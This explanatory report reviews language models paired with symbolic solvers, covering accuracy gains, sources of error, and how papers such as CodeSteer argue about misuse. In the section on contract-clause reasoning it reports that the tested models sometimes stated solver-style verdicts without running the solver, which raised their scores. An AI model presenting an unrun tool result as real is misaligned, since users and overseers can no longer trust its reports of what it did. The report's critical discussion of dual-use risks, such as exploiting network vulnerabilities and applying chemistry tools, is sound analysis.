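# Language models with symbolic solvers: capability gains, possible misuse and how to assess the combined system

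## How a language model works with a symbolic solver

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each time estimating from its training what is likely to come next. It handles ordinary language very well, but this method does not guarantee that every step of a long calculation or deduction is right. A symbolic solver manipulates exact symbols by fixed rules, so its results follow from its input, but it accepts only a strict formal language and cannot process ordinary English. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have been combining the two, using the model to handle the language and the solver to do the computation.

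Symbolic solvers include equation solvers and computer algebra systems, which work out unknowns and rearrange formulas. Constraint solvers look for values that satisfy a list of conditions, planners look for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and proof checkers verify formal proofs line by line. Each of these can be a tool, which is a program that a language model can call while it works. Calculators, search engines and Python interpreters are also tools. The scaffold is the software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The model, tools and scaffold together make up a tool-augmented system.

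### The loop

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three stages. First, the model translates the problem from ordinary language into the exact input the solver accepts, a step known as formalisation. The solver then computes a result. Finally, the model or a simple rule turns the solver's output into an answer. In a puzzle about the ages of vehicles, for example, this stage might turn "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" into "the convertible is the oldest". If the solver rejects its input, the scaffold sends the error message to the model and asks for a corrected version, repeating this until the input works or the attempts run out.

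How much work the model hands over depends on the tool. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) splits problem-solving into parsing the question, planning the steps to the answer and executing the plan. A model that writes out its reasoning in plain text, as a "chain of thought", does all three itself. If it writes a Python program instead, the interpreter executes the plan, but the model still has to work out the order of the steps. With a constraint solver, the model only states what must be true, and the solver does both the planning and the execution.

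Logic-LM sends every problem through the same fixed stages, and its designers chose in advance which solver handles each type of problem. With tool calling, the model determines when to use a solver. It can produce a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments; the scaffold then runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (Szeider, 2025) introduces the MCP Solver, which works this way. The model adds, replaces or deletes one line of the formalisation at a time, and the server checks each change immediately and returns any error. Once the model treats the formalisation as complete, it calls the solver with a time limit. A separate reviewer, which is the same language model without the conversation history, then compares the solution with the original problem.

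Szeider ran twenty problems five times each with Claude Sonnet 4, checked the results by hand and found all hundred correct. This is a good result, but the set of problems was small and he chose them himself. He describes the setup as sufficient for encoding problems of "small or medium complexity".

Letting the model choose its tools also introduces errors. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) point out that reliability depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results of different calls, and they call both steps "often brittle". One response is CodeSteer, which trains a second model to guide the choice between code and plain text.

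### A worked example

The English puzzle-maker Henry Dudeney published this sum in 1924:

```
    S E N D
  + M O R E
  ---------
  M O N E Y
```

Each letter stands for a digit, different letters stand for different digits, and no number begins with zero. Eight letters and ten digits allow 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,814,400 assignments. A person could find the right one with patience. A language model working in plain text might also find it, or might lose track of a carry halfway. With a solver at hand, it would write something close to the program that Simonis, in *Basic Constraint Reasoning*, a set of course slides, uses to teach the method:

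- S, E, N, D, M, O, R and Y are whole numbers from 0 to 9.
- All eight are different.
- S ≠ 0 and M ≠ 0.
- (1000S + 100E + 10N + D) + (1000M + 100O + 10R + E) = 10000M + 1000O + 100N + 10E + Y.

None of these lines contains any hint of how to find the answer. The solver begins by collecting terms, which gives

1000S + 91E + 10R + D = 9000M + 900O + 90N + Y.

Then it compares the ranges of the two sides. The left side can be at most 9,918 (every letter at 9) and the right side at least 9,000 (M at 1, the rest at 0), so both sides lie between 9,000 and 9,918. On the left, everything except 1000S adds up to at most 918, so S has to be 9. On the right, M can only be 1. O can then only be 0 or 1, and M is already 1, so O is 0. The other five letters share the digits 2 to 8, and the equation simplifies to 91E + 10R + D = 90N + Y. Repeating the comparison narrows E to between 4 and 7 and N to between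 5 and 8, after which comparing ranges rules out no more values.

The solver now has to try values for E systematically. With E = 4, the left side is at most 452 and the right side is at least 452, which forces both R and D to be 8. Two letters cannot share a digit, so the solver goes back and tries E = 5. N then has to be 6 and R has to be 8, which leaves 7 as the only possible value for D. The left side comes to 542, so Y is 2. E = 6 and E = 7 give no solution. The solver returns the list 9, 5, 6, 7, 1, 0, 8, 2, and the model has to match the numbers to the letters in the right order and report that 9567 + 1085 = 10652.

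Schulte and Smolka (2003), in *Example: Send More Money*, gave the same puzzle to a different solver and got the same single solution. They compared the solver's small search tree with the 10<sup>8</sup> candidates that a naive program would test by trying every digit for every letter.

### Where errors enter

The model could easily leave out the third line, which rules out leading zeros, because that rule is a convention of such puzzles and doesn't appear in the sum. When Simonis runs the program without it, the solver finds 25 solutions, the first of which is 2817 + 0368 = 03185. The arithmetic is right and all the stated conditions hold, but the program is, in Simonis's words, "solving a different problem".

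A solver is sound if every solution it returns satisfies the formulas it received. Soundness therefore guarantees a correct answer to the formalised problem, but not to the problem the user had in mind. Ye and colleagues use the solver to detect some formalisation mistakes, namely formulas that contradict each other or allow several answers, and their system can then decline to answer. This check would detect the error in a formalisation that gives 25 solutions to a puzzle that should have one. A scaffold that asks only for the first solution would return 03185 without a warning.

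As a first approximation, then,

P(correct answer) ≈ P(faithful formalisation) × P(solver finishes in time, given that formalisation).

It is only an approximation. A faulty formalisation sometimes hits the right answer by luck, particularly on a multiple-choice test, and the model can misreport a correct result. But the product is a useful way to read experiments, and Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, measured something very close to it. They asked three models to write solving programs for 100 combinatorial problems (scheduling, packing, routing and so on) and ran the programs on 4,577 instances with a limit of 256 seconds each. Their two factors are the share of instances that got an answer in time and the share of those answers that were right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, the figures were:

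| What the model wrote | Answered in time | Right, among those answered | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own search algorithm in Python | 70.8% | 85.6% | 60.6% |
| Constraints for the solver OR-Tools, in Python | 81.6% | 87.8% | 71.6% |
| Constraints for the same solver, in the language MiniZinc | 58.8% | 92.5% | 54.4% |

The last two rows use the same solver, so the 17-point gap between them probably comes from the language the model had to write in. MiniZinc programs produced answers much less often, but those answers were more often right, perhaps because MiniZinc checks a program more strictly before it runs.

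Most failures in these experiments were instances with no answer, and nearly all of those were time-outs. The researchers also manually checked the problems that produced about 90% of one common type of wrong answer from the OR-Tools programs in Python, and every case they examined was a mistranslation. In 38% of these cases, the model had silently dropped one or two conditions from a long description, as with the missing zero rule but on a larger scale. In another 16%, it had apparently recognised a familiar problem and written down the textbook version instead of the one it was given.

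On other material, the formalisation fails much earlier. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4 analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, only 32.6% of its formalisations ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. Sending the error messages back for repair raised the share that ran to 39.8%, but accuracy among those fell to 58.8%. That makes sense because error messages report broken grammar, and a formalisation that puts Dan above Eve when the text puts him below her is still grammatical. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) keeps the same two measures separate for this reason. The choice of solver also matters, because each has its own input language. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, found that GPT-4o correctly answered 36% of a set of expert-written logic problems with the solver Z3 and 66.5% with Prover9.

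Lam and colleagues also give an example of a fact that a solver cannot supply. Told that people like Mark love barbecue, almost any reader will agree that Mark is human, but the solver will not, because that fact is not in its input. Real documents often have such gaps. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) re-examined 400 pairs of contract clauses and conclusions from an existing dataset. In 71 pairs, the conclusion had originally been labelled as implied but did not strictly follow without an unstated assumption.

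The same study found errors at the interpretation stage. The researchers asked five models to formalise each clause, run the solver and report its verdict. All five sometimes reported a verdict in the solver's style without running anything, and the verdict disagreed with what Z3 returned on the same formulas. This could raise the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.0% when it gave the verdict itself and 74.5% when Z3 did. A user who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the solver ran, but the scaffold's log of tool calls would show it.

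### From program-aided models to built-in tools

The early systems used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are out of date, but their designs are still used. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, November 2022) had a model write a short Python program for each word problem and left the calculation to the interpreter. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, February 2023) trained a model to choose which tool to call, when, and with what arguments. The tools included a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. Other researchers later expressed Toolformer's gain as a multiple of training compute.

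Work with solvers in the strict sense began in spring 2023. In *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers* (He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues, 2023), the model writes equations and an equation solver solves them. This did about as well as PAL on ordinary school problems and 20 percentage points better on harder algebra problems. SatLM and Logic-LM followed in May. SatLM also had no advantage over program-writing on a general set of word problems (71.8% against 72.7%), but it had a large one on the subset that calls for systems of equations (69.4% against 43.4%). A program has to specify the steps to the answer, and in those problems the steps are the hardest thing to work out. Using a solver did not always help. On one set of simple deductions, GPT-4 scored 98.8% by reasoning in plain text and 83.2% inside Logic-LM.

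Tools then moved from research code into products. In July 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying subscribers access to Code Interpreter, a protected environment in which the model writes and runs Python. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and Szeider reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted it by 2025. Tool calling is now a standard feature of the leading models, and the main commercial assistants routinely run code. Z3, OR-Tools and several computer algebra systems have Python interfaces, so a model with a Python interpreter can use them without a specially built system, provided the environment includes the right library.

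### Three effects behind one word

Most of these studies report their gains as accuracy, and the word covers three different changes.

One gain is fewer mistakes on tasks that the model already attempts with some success. In PAL, a model solved 72.0% of a standard set of school mathematics problems with the interpreter and 65.6% without it. When the researchers put numbers of up to seven digits into the same problems, the figures fell to 61.2% and 23.1%. They compared the model's plain-text reasoning on 25 problems with and without the large numbers and found it nearly identical in 16 of them, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic rather than the method.

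A tool can also let a model do tasks that it would almost never complete alone. Suppose a model gets each step of a deduction right 95% of the time, and that the steps are independent. It will complete ten steps about 60% of the time and a hundred steps about 0.6% of the time. A solver carries out all hundred steps exactly. The model still has to formalise the problem, but how hard that is depends mainly on how long and tangled the description is, and much less on the length of the solution. Pan and colleagues saw the start of this effect with Logic-LM, whose lead over plain-text reasoning grew from 7.1% on problems that needed no chained steps to 39.4% on those that needed up to five.

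The last change is in cost. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the user can tell success from failure, one success costs *c*/*p* on average. A solver can raise *p*, and it can also lower *c*, because a program written once will handle new cases without the model. In the experiments of Wang, Song and colleagues, each program served a median of 60 instances. A tool may also let a cheaper model do the work of a more expensive one. Gao and colleagues reported that PAL, running on OpenAI's model Codex, beat Google's much larger PaLM-540B by 15 points on the school mathematics problems, but Codex was already almost 9 points ahead without the interpreter, so only part of the lead came from the tool. The evidence is clearer on another of their datasets, where PaLM-540B scored 79.0%, Codex alone scored 74.8%, and Codex with the interpreter scored 79.4%. The loop between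 model and solver also adds to the cost. Szeider's problems each used between about 59,000 and 826,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

These distinctions matter because solvers are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A list of constraints doesn't show why someone wants them satisfied. The three changes have very different effects on misuse, which is a person's deliberate use of a system to cause harm. Someone who can already carry out a harmful task and check the result gains little from a few percent fewer errors. If a previously infeasible task becomes feasible, more people can do the harm, and the range of harms may also grow. If each attempt takes fewer resources, the same person can try more often or against more targets, and a high failure rate is no longer much of an obstacle when failures use up almost nothing and a single success is enough.

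Reliability matters a good deal, however, when a failed attempt is expensive or exposes the person, and a long task is feasible only if each step is reliable enough, as the hundred-step deduction shows. Defenders also get the same tools. School mathematics, logic puzzles and contract clauses are poor guides to how hard a harmful task would be to formalise; judging by the law school questions, it could be very hard. An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish greater reliability from new capability. A gain of ten points may mean slightly fewer errors on every task in the test, or that a tenth of the tasks went from never working to always working.

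## CodeSteer: a large accuracy gain and a brief warning about misuse

*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates for individual tasks as well as an average, which makes it easier to tell whether a system can do new tasks or only makes fewer mistakes on tasks it could already do. The researchers' system raised the score of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, from 53.3 to 86.4 on a set of 37 puzzles and calculations, and their experiments are good evidence for this gain. In a short statement on social impact, they also warn that symbolic computing could be misused, but the experiments provide hardly any evidence for that.

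### How a small model guides a large one

GPT-4o could already write and run code through Code Interpreter, but it did not choose well between code and text. When multiplying numbers, it used text for easy problems and code for hard ones, and got both right. On problems of medium difficulty, it often used text and made mistakes.

Even when GPT-4o wrote code, the code sometimes did nothing to solve the problem. In the game of 24, players use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Given 3, 5, 8 and 13, GPT-4o wrote in text that (3 × 8) − (13 − 5) equals 24, then wrote a Python program that calculated only that expression, which equals 16. With a different prompt, it wrote a program that tried the numbers in every order with every combination of operations.

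CodeSteer adds a second model to deal with both problems. The guide is a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes it small by the standards of the time. A task goes through the system like this:

1. The guide reads the task and tells GPT-4o to solve it in text or in code.
2. GPT-4o gives a complete answer. If the answer is a program, the scaffold runs it for up to 30 seconds.
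3. A fixed script, the "symbolic checker", scans the program for loops, arithmetic and other signs of real computation. If the score is low, it adds a note that the code may be too simple for the task.
4. In a separate request, the "self-answer checker", GPT-4o writes and runs a program that tests its own answer against the conditions of the task.
5. The guide reads the answer and both reports, and either accepts the answer or sends a new instruction. It might ask for a more thorough search, or switch to text after several programs have failed. After five rounds the system returns whatever answer it has.

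The guide never solves the task itself. Chen compares it to a trainer who may not be better than the star athlete but can still make helpful suggestions (MIT, 2025).

"Symbolic computing" has a loose meaning here. GPT-4o's programs can call an equation solver, but many of them try possibilities until one fits, so CodeSteer is closer to PAL's program-writing than to a system that sends every problem to a dedicated solver. The answer check can also miss a mistake because GPT-4o writes both the answer and the test, so if it misreads a condition, the same error can appear in both.

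Chen and colleagues trained the guide in two stages, on 28 of the 37 tasks. First they had GPT-4o play both roles, with extra hints, and kept about 12,000 exchanges that ended in a correct answer. The small model learned to imitate the guide's side of these exchanges, with double weight on the last two rounds. Then they gave it about 5,500 pairs of alternative instructions and trained it to prefer the better one. An instruction that ended the exchange in round *i* scored 15 − *i* if the answer was right and −*i* if it was wrong. An earlier instruction scored the average of the scores that followed from it. This scoring rewards quick right answers, but it would also reward giving up quickly, since −2 is better than −5, so they used only pairs in which at least one instruction had a positive score.

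### The test and its results

The test set, SymBench, draws on two earlier collections that together contain 45 tasks. Chen and colleagues kept the 37 that they judged still difficult for GPT-4o and wrote programs that generate new questions of adjustable difficulty. They tested each task with 100 questions. The guide had been trained on 28 of the tasks, though not on the test questions, and had no training on the other nine.

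Their headline figure is a normalised score. For method *j* it is

AveNorm<sub>j</sub> = (1/N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ij</sub> / max(s<sub>i</sub>),

where N is the number of tasks, s<sub>ij</sub> is the method's success rate on task *i*, and max(s<sub>i</sub>) is the best success rate that any of the compared methods reached on that task. So 86.4 does not mean that CodeSteer solved 86.4% of the questions. On one task about combining blocks by rules, it solved 29% and got full marks, because nothing else did better. The plain average of its success rates is 75.2%, against 46.7% for GPT-4o alone, 62.8% for GPT-4o with Code Interpreter and 72.3% for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length in text before answering. The order stays the same, but the numbers are less flattering.

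| System | Normalised score | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 53.3 | 566 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o, told always to write code | 69.6 | 950 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o with Code Interpreter | 70.5 | 1,176 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, with one choice between code and text by a trained small model | 77.9 | 587 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 86.4 | 4,693 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (long reasoning in text) | 76.8 | 6,397 | 68.6 |
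| o1 | 82.7 | not available | 70.5 |

About half of the 33-point gain was already available from Code Interpreter, an ordinary commercial product. In the fourth row, a single well-trained choice between code and text brought GPT-4o to 77.9 with hardly more tokens than it used alone, not counting the small model's own tokens. The remaining 8.5 points took eight times as many. Most of the improvement therefore required few extra GPT-4o tokens, which matters for misuse as much as for legitimate use.

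On the nine task types that the guide had not seen in training, the score rose from 34.5 to 81.3, a larger gain than on the types it had trained on. This is evidence against simple memorisation, though the nine come from the same two collections as the rest and look much like them. The guide also worked with models it had not trained with. On five of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 29.1 to 92.0, Mistral Large's from 31.0 to 59.8 and GPT-3.5's from 8.6 to 42.3. However, Mistral Large's score on the eight queens puzzle fell from 60% to 41%.

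All of these models are now old. OpenAI followed o1 with o3 and o4-mini, which can run code while reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists o4-mini with tools at 99.5% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, and o1 without tools at 79.2%, but o4-mini is also a better model. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in December 2026, is several generations newer. Later experiments have tested solvers with newer models. The pattern of where code helps may last longer than CodeSteer's scores.

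### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues ran ablations, removing one part of CodeSteer at a time to measure its contribution. The normalised score fell from 86.4 to 79.1 without the second stage of training, to 77.3 without the check on code complexity, and to 75.0 without the check on the answer. Removing the answer check did the most harm on unfamiliar tasks, where the score fell from 81.3 to 64.2, compared with a fall from 88.1 to 78.5 on the tasks used in training. This is probably because the guide had learned what works on familiar tasks but needed the check to flag errors on new ones.

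The CodeSteer paper also tested GPT-4o as the guide, with detailed hints but no special training. This setup scored 74.8, so the much smaller, specially trained model gave better guidance.

None of these ablations removes only the code. GPT-4o reasoning step by step in text scored 52.1, but it had one attempt, whereas CodeSteer allows up to five rounds with a check after each. Some of the 33-point gain must come from the extra attempts, and the experiment can't show how much comes from them and how much from exact computation.

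*SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) comes closer to isolating the solver's effect. In this system, a model writes one complete program that uses SymPy, a computer algebra library for Python. With the small model GPT-5-nano, it solved 65.0% of 60 AIME problems, against 51.7% for the best text-only method. Removing the loop that repairs faulty programs lowered accuracy to 61.7%, and also removing the checks inside the program lowered it to 58.5%. When ordinary numerical Python then replaced SymPy, accuracy fell to 48.3%, slightly below the text-only method. That last drop of about ten points is a difference of about six problems, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that exact algebra contributed something that ordinary calculation did not.

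### An uneven gain

The success rates for single tasks, in per cent, differ far more than the averages:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | With Code Interpreter | With CodeSteer | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Multiplying numbers | 11 | 75 | 95 | 43 |
| Game of 24 | 17 | 18 | 93 | 80 |
| Eight queens | 8 | 44 | 78 | 84 |
| School mathematics with large numbers | 78 | 79 | 77 | 79 |
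| Blocksworld (stacking blocks in order) | 43 | 42 | 52 | 100 |
| "Cryptanalysis" | 20 | 0 | 24 | 60 |
| BoxNet (robot arms moving boxes) | 37 | 37 | 29 | 45 |

CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's success rate by 60 points or more on nine of the 37 tasks, and those nine account for over two thirds of the total gain. The rate changed by ten points or less on 17 tasks, and fell on six of those.

Sudoku is a clear case of a new ability, because GPT-4o alone solved none of the 100 puzzles and solved all of them with CodeSteer. The gain didn't depend on CodeSteer's guidance, though, since GPT-4o also solved every puzzle with Code Interpreter or when simply told to write code. In the game of 24, the guidance was responsible for the improvement. Code Interpreter barely helped, and telling GPT-4o to write code lowered its accuracy to 11%, probably because it kept producing programs that only restated its guess.

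The tasks with the largest gains are easy to formalise, because the question states all the rules and a short program can apply them, but the computation is too long or repetitive to do reliably in text. Tasks that need a sensible model of a situation gained much less. In BoxNet, for example, the task is to plan how robot arms, each confined to its own cell, can pass coloured boxes to matching targets in as few steps as possible. GPT-4o scored 37% on its own and 1% with instructions to write code. CodeSteer scored 29%, which may be a real loss compared with GPT-4o alone, but with 100 questions a difference of eight points could easily be chance.

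Despite its name, the "Cryptanalysis" task is a logic puzzle much like the board game Mastermind, so its results are not evidence for or against a model's ability in real cryptography. The model has to deduce the code of a combination lock, made up of numbers and letters with no repeats, from several guesses and the feedback on each. The rise from 20% to 24% is well within chance, and o1 did far better by reasoning in text. A program could solve such a puzzle by testing every combination against the feedback, so GPT-4o probably struggled to translate the feedback into exact conditions.

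CodeSteer has a higher average than o1, but o1 did better on 20 tasks, CodeSteer on 15, and they tied on two. Without Sudoku, CodeSteer's lead in the normalised score shrinks from 3.7 points to about one. Long reasoning in text and exact computation evidently helped with different tasks, so it made sense for later models to combine them.

### Two arguments in one impact statement

CodeSteer's two-paragraph impact statement contains two separate arguments about misuse. The first is that steering techniques for producing harmless text could, "with a single sign change", produce harmful text instead. The second is that the paper's method improves what a model can do by adding symbolic computing, which "may also be misused for harmful purposes". Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefits probably outweigh the harms.

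The steering argument comes from a different kind of research. Nearly the same sentences appear in the impact statement of Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, where they fit the method well. Zhao and colleagues sample text from a target distribution

σ(s) ∝ p<sub>0</sub>(s) × φ(s),

in which p<sub>0</sub>(s) is the probability that the original model gives to a text *s*, and φ(s) is a score for some property of the text. If harmless texts get high scores, the method produces more of them. If someone reverses the scoring, the same method produces harmful ones. The researchers did use it to draw undesirable text from a model, because such text is useful in safety training and testing, so in their case the warning has both a mechanism and a demonstration.

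*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes how a method that steers text away from toxic language could similarly be reversed, but also gives a reason not to worry much. The method works on models that only continue a text, and toxic continuations would be of little use to a malicious person.

The steering argument is weak as a warning about CodeSteer, because CodeSteer steers between text and code, and neither is the harmful option. The closest equivalent to a sign change would be reversing the score used in training. A wrong answer in round *i* would then earn *i* points and a right one *i* − 15, so the guide would learn to lead GPT-4o to wrong answers, with later ones scoring higher. Someone could conceivably use such a guide for sabotage, but mostly it would be a bad assistant.

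The capability argument applies to CodeSteer, but there is good evidence only for the claim that the system can do things GPT-4o alone could not, and none for the claim about misuse. Every task in SymBench is a harmless puzzle or exercise. Chen and colleagues did not test a harmful task or compare what a malicious person could do with and without CodeSteer. That comparison matters because such a person already had Code Interpreter. CodeSteer adds 16 points over Code Interpreter, rather than the 33 it adds over GPT-4o alone, and it adds nothing on Sudoku.

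GPT-4o still writes every answer in CodeSteer, so it would presumably refuse the same requests as it does on its own, unless the guide's instructions or the splitting of a task into rounds weakened its refusals. The paper reports no test of this. But the researchers released the guide, its training data and the code, so anyone with access to a capable model can build the system and choose a model that refuses less.

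The task results suggest which harmful tasks a solver might help with most. It should help a great deal with a task that resembles Sudoku, which has complete rules and an answer that a program can check, but not with one that resembles BoxNet. This is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require a suitable harmful task and a controlled comparison with and without the tool.

Chen and colleagues give even less support for their conclusion that the benefits outweigh the harms. They list no specific harms and don't compare harms with benefits. The benefits they name are those of "evaluation and steering language model output", which belong to the argument about steering, so the gain from symbolic computing isn't counted. Their conclusion may well be right, since the tasks are low-risk, but they don't show that it is.

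### What similar papers warn of

Such statements are thin partly because researchers often write them to meet a general requirement. *EGL-SCA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which calls for a discussion of negative effects where there is a direct path to a harmful application. The checklist exempts very general work, so researchers don't have to point out that a better method for training neural networks could speed up the making of deepfakes. A system for solving puzzles with code is somewhere between these cases. Three papers on similar systems are more specific than CodeSteer about the harm or the remedy, but they too leave largely untested how that harm or remedy relates to the measured gain.

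Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues name cheating on assignments and standardised tests as a possible misuse. Of the harms, this one most closely matches a measured ability, because SymCode solves the kind of problem that students are set. As remedies they suggest detecting AI-generated code and assessing students' reasoning as well as their final answers. But on MATH-500, an easier set of school competition problems, GPT-5-nano scored 93.4% by reasoning in text and 91.4% with the full SymCode system, so a student cheating with that model on problems of that level would gain nothing from the solver. The two other models in the study gained between four and five points over their best text-only method.

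Yuan and colleagues describe a more serious harm. Their system solves problems about graphs (networks of points and links), such as finding the shortest route or the maximum flow. It writes its own tools during training and keeps the ones that pass its checks. With GPT-5.4-nano as the underlying model, it solved 92.0% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 38.0% for the version without tools. On the benchmark with the most realistic problems, the figures were 79.5% and 3.0%, so the tools came close to making an infeasible task feasible.

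CodeSteer warns that, without strict human oversight, people could repurpose the system's abilities for "analyzing and exploiting network vulnerabilities". This is conceivable, since a computer network is also a graph, but none of the paper's test problems involves a vulnerability, and finding the shortest path through a network is very different from breaking into it. The paper's safeguard was to run the tools in sandboxes, which are cut off from other systems. This is sensible protection during an experiment, but it doesn't stop someone else from running the same method outside a sandbox or acting on a correct answer produced inside one.

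Li and colleagues trained reasoning models to use Python more effectively, starting from only 30 hand-edited examples. They write that the improved abilities could be misused "if not properly secured" and recommend access controls, but they don't name a particular misuse. Access controls can do little here because they also released their models and code publicly. A company can refuse service to a suspicious customer, but it can't take back a model that the customer has downloaded.

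One result in the same paper bears on misuse more directly than its discussion of misuse does. Li and colleagues trained their larger model only on mathematics, then gave it chemistry questions from a set of difficult science problems. It used RDKit, a Python library for working with molecular structures, in 81.3% of cases, although neither the training examples nor the prompts had mentioned it. The model it was built from never used the library. Accuracy rose from 40.6% to 47.5%, and the model used 29% fewer tokens. RDKit is public and well known, so the model had probably learned about it in its original training and then learned from the mathematics training to use code more often. The questions were harmless and the gain in accuracy was modest. Still, the tendency to use code carried over from mathematics to chemistry, where exact computation has more obvious harmful uses than in Sudoku,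 and an assessment that tested only mathematics would have missed this.

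## Later experiments: when a solver helps and what happens to the reasoning

CodeSteer's largest gains came on puzzles that are easy to state but laborious to solve. Later studies varied the type and length of the problems more systematically, and some examined how the model reached its answer. They suggest that solvers still help with long searches and long deductions, though recent models no longer need them on many of the tests where the early systems did well. A model with a tool can also give the right answer while explaining it less well, or while hardly using the tool at all.

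### Long searches with explicit rules

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares GPT-4o's reasoning in text with programs it wrote for a solver. The hardest problems in the study were Zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives next to whom in a row of houses. The task is to work out each occupant's name, lunch, favourite colour and so on. With *H* houses and *F* features, there are (*H*!)<sup>*F*</sup> possible arrangements, which is 216 for three houses and three features and about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> for six of each.

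GPT-4o wrote its programs either in Python, with a library for constraints or equations, or in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and rules. These are its success rates in per cent, including those on the school problems with large numbers that PAL's designers had made:

| Method | Large numbers | Easy Zebra puzzles | Hard Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 69.1 | 77.9 | 8.9 |
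| Prolog, no example | 71.3 | 64.6 | 15.0 |
| Prolog, one worked example | 78.0 | 96.8 | 44.0 |
| Python, no example | 75.7 | 69.7 | 26.5 |
| Python, one worked example | 72.6 | 96.4 | 62.1 |

On hard puzzles, the Python solver raised GPT-4o's score by about 18 points, and one worked example added another 36. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write its own step-by-step procedure and skip steps. The example showed it how to copy each clue into the program as a comment and write the matching constraint underneath. Testers who only told GPT-4o to use Python would have missed two thirds of the gain, so the measured benefit of a solver depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do.

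Text had a larger advantage when the problem left more unstated. On ordinary school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 94.6% in text and 87.7% with Python. On questions that require a chain of inferences from scientific facts, which leave out many assumptions that the solver needs, it scored 81.8% in text and only 27.4% with Prolog.

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps only when a problem needs little implicit reasoning and a lot of search. This is slightly too strong, because programs also did better on the sums with large numbers, which need exact arithmetic but hardly any search. The score of a much weaker model, CodeLlama-13B, rose even on ordinary school mathematics, from 22.1% to 38.9%.

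The solver's advantage is also limited on larger puzzles. On puzzles with six houses and six features, GPT-4o with Python solved 12.5%. With Prolog, it solved 70% of puzzles with four houses and five features, but none when the number of features rose to six. A drop this sudden seems more likely to come from the search running out of time than from errors in translating the puzzles.

The study begins by discussing models that reason at length, but it tested none of them, and GPT-4o is now old. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) describes much the same pattern, in which general models do very well on simple Zebra puzzles but struggle with complex ones, and systems that pair a model with a solver consistently do better.

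### Newer models and longer deductions

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one attempt, either reasoning in text or writing a formalisation that the solver ran once. If the solver rejected the formalisation, the system guessed the answer.

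On three standard logic tests, the solver changed the average score of the four main models by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. Logic-LM had earlier gained 11.55 points on one of these tests with GPT-4. The newer models already scored between 96% and 100% when they reasoned in text, so a solver could barely improve their scores.

The researchers then generated harder problems, with up to 17 steps of deduction. The task in each is to decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain, given a list of facts and rules.

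| Steps needed | Right in text | Right with solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The study's summary reports 76.7% for the solver and 62.2% for text. These figures are each method's accuracy on the longest problems divided by its accuracy on the shortest (73.7 ÷ 96.0 and 59.3 ÷ 95.3), not success rates.

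The overall scores probably understate both the difficulty of the longest problems and the solver's advantage. A solver returns "uncertain" when it can prove neither the statement nor its opposite, so it will still answer the "uncertain" questions correctly if the formalisation has left out an important rule. Both methods got more than 94% of those questions right. On the 181 longest problems where the answer was true or false, the separate rates for each answer imply that the text method was right about 36% of the time and the solver about 57%.

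The solver method's scores fell on longer problems because the model had more to translate and became less consistent in defining and reusing terms. The solver's advantage may also be smaller on natural documents. The researchers built the problems from formal logic and discarded any on which the solver and a model gave different answers, so they describe the measured advantage as an upper bound. However, they did not allow retries, which usually help solver systems.

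Results varied widely among smaller models. Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, gained between 2 and 10 points from the solver on the standard tests and came close to GPT-5. GPT-5-nano did far worse with the solver, falling from 98.8% to 45.0% on one test. A solver can therefore make up for a weaker model's reasoning, but only if the model can write valid input. Training can improve this skill. Sun and Meel (2026) trained models to call solvers over several turns in *SAT-RL*, and report substantial gains on both familiar and unfamiliar logic tasks.

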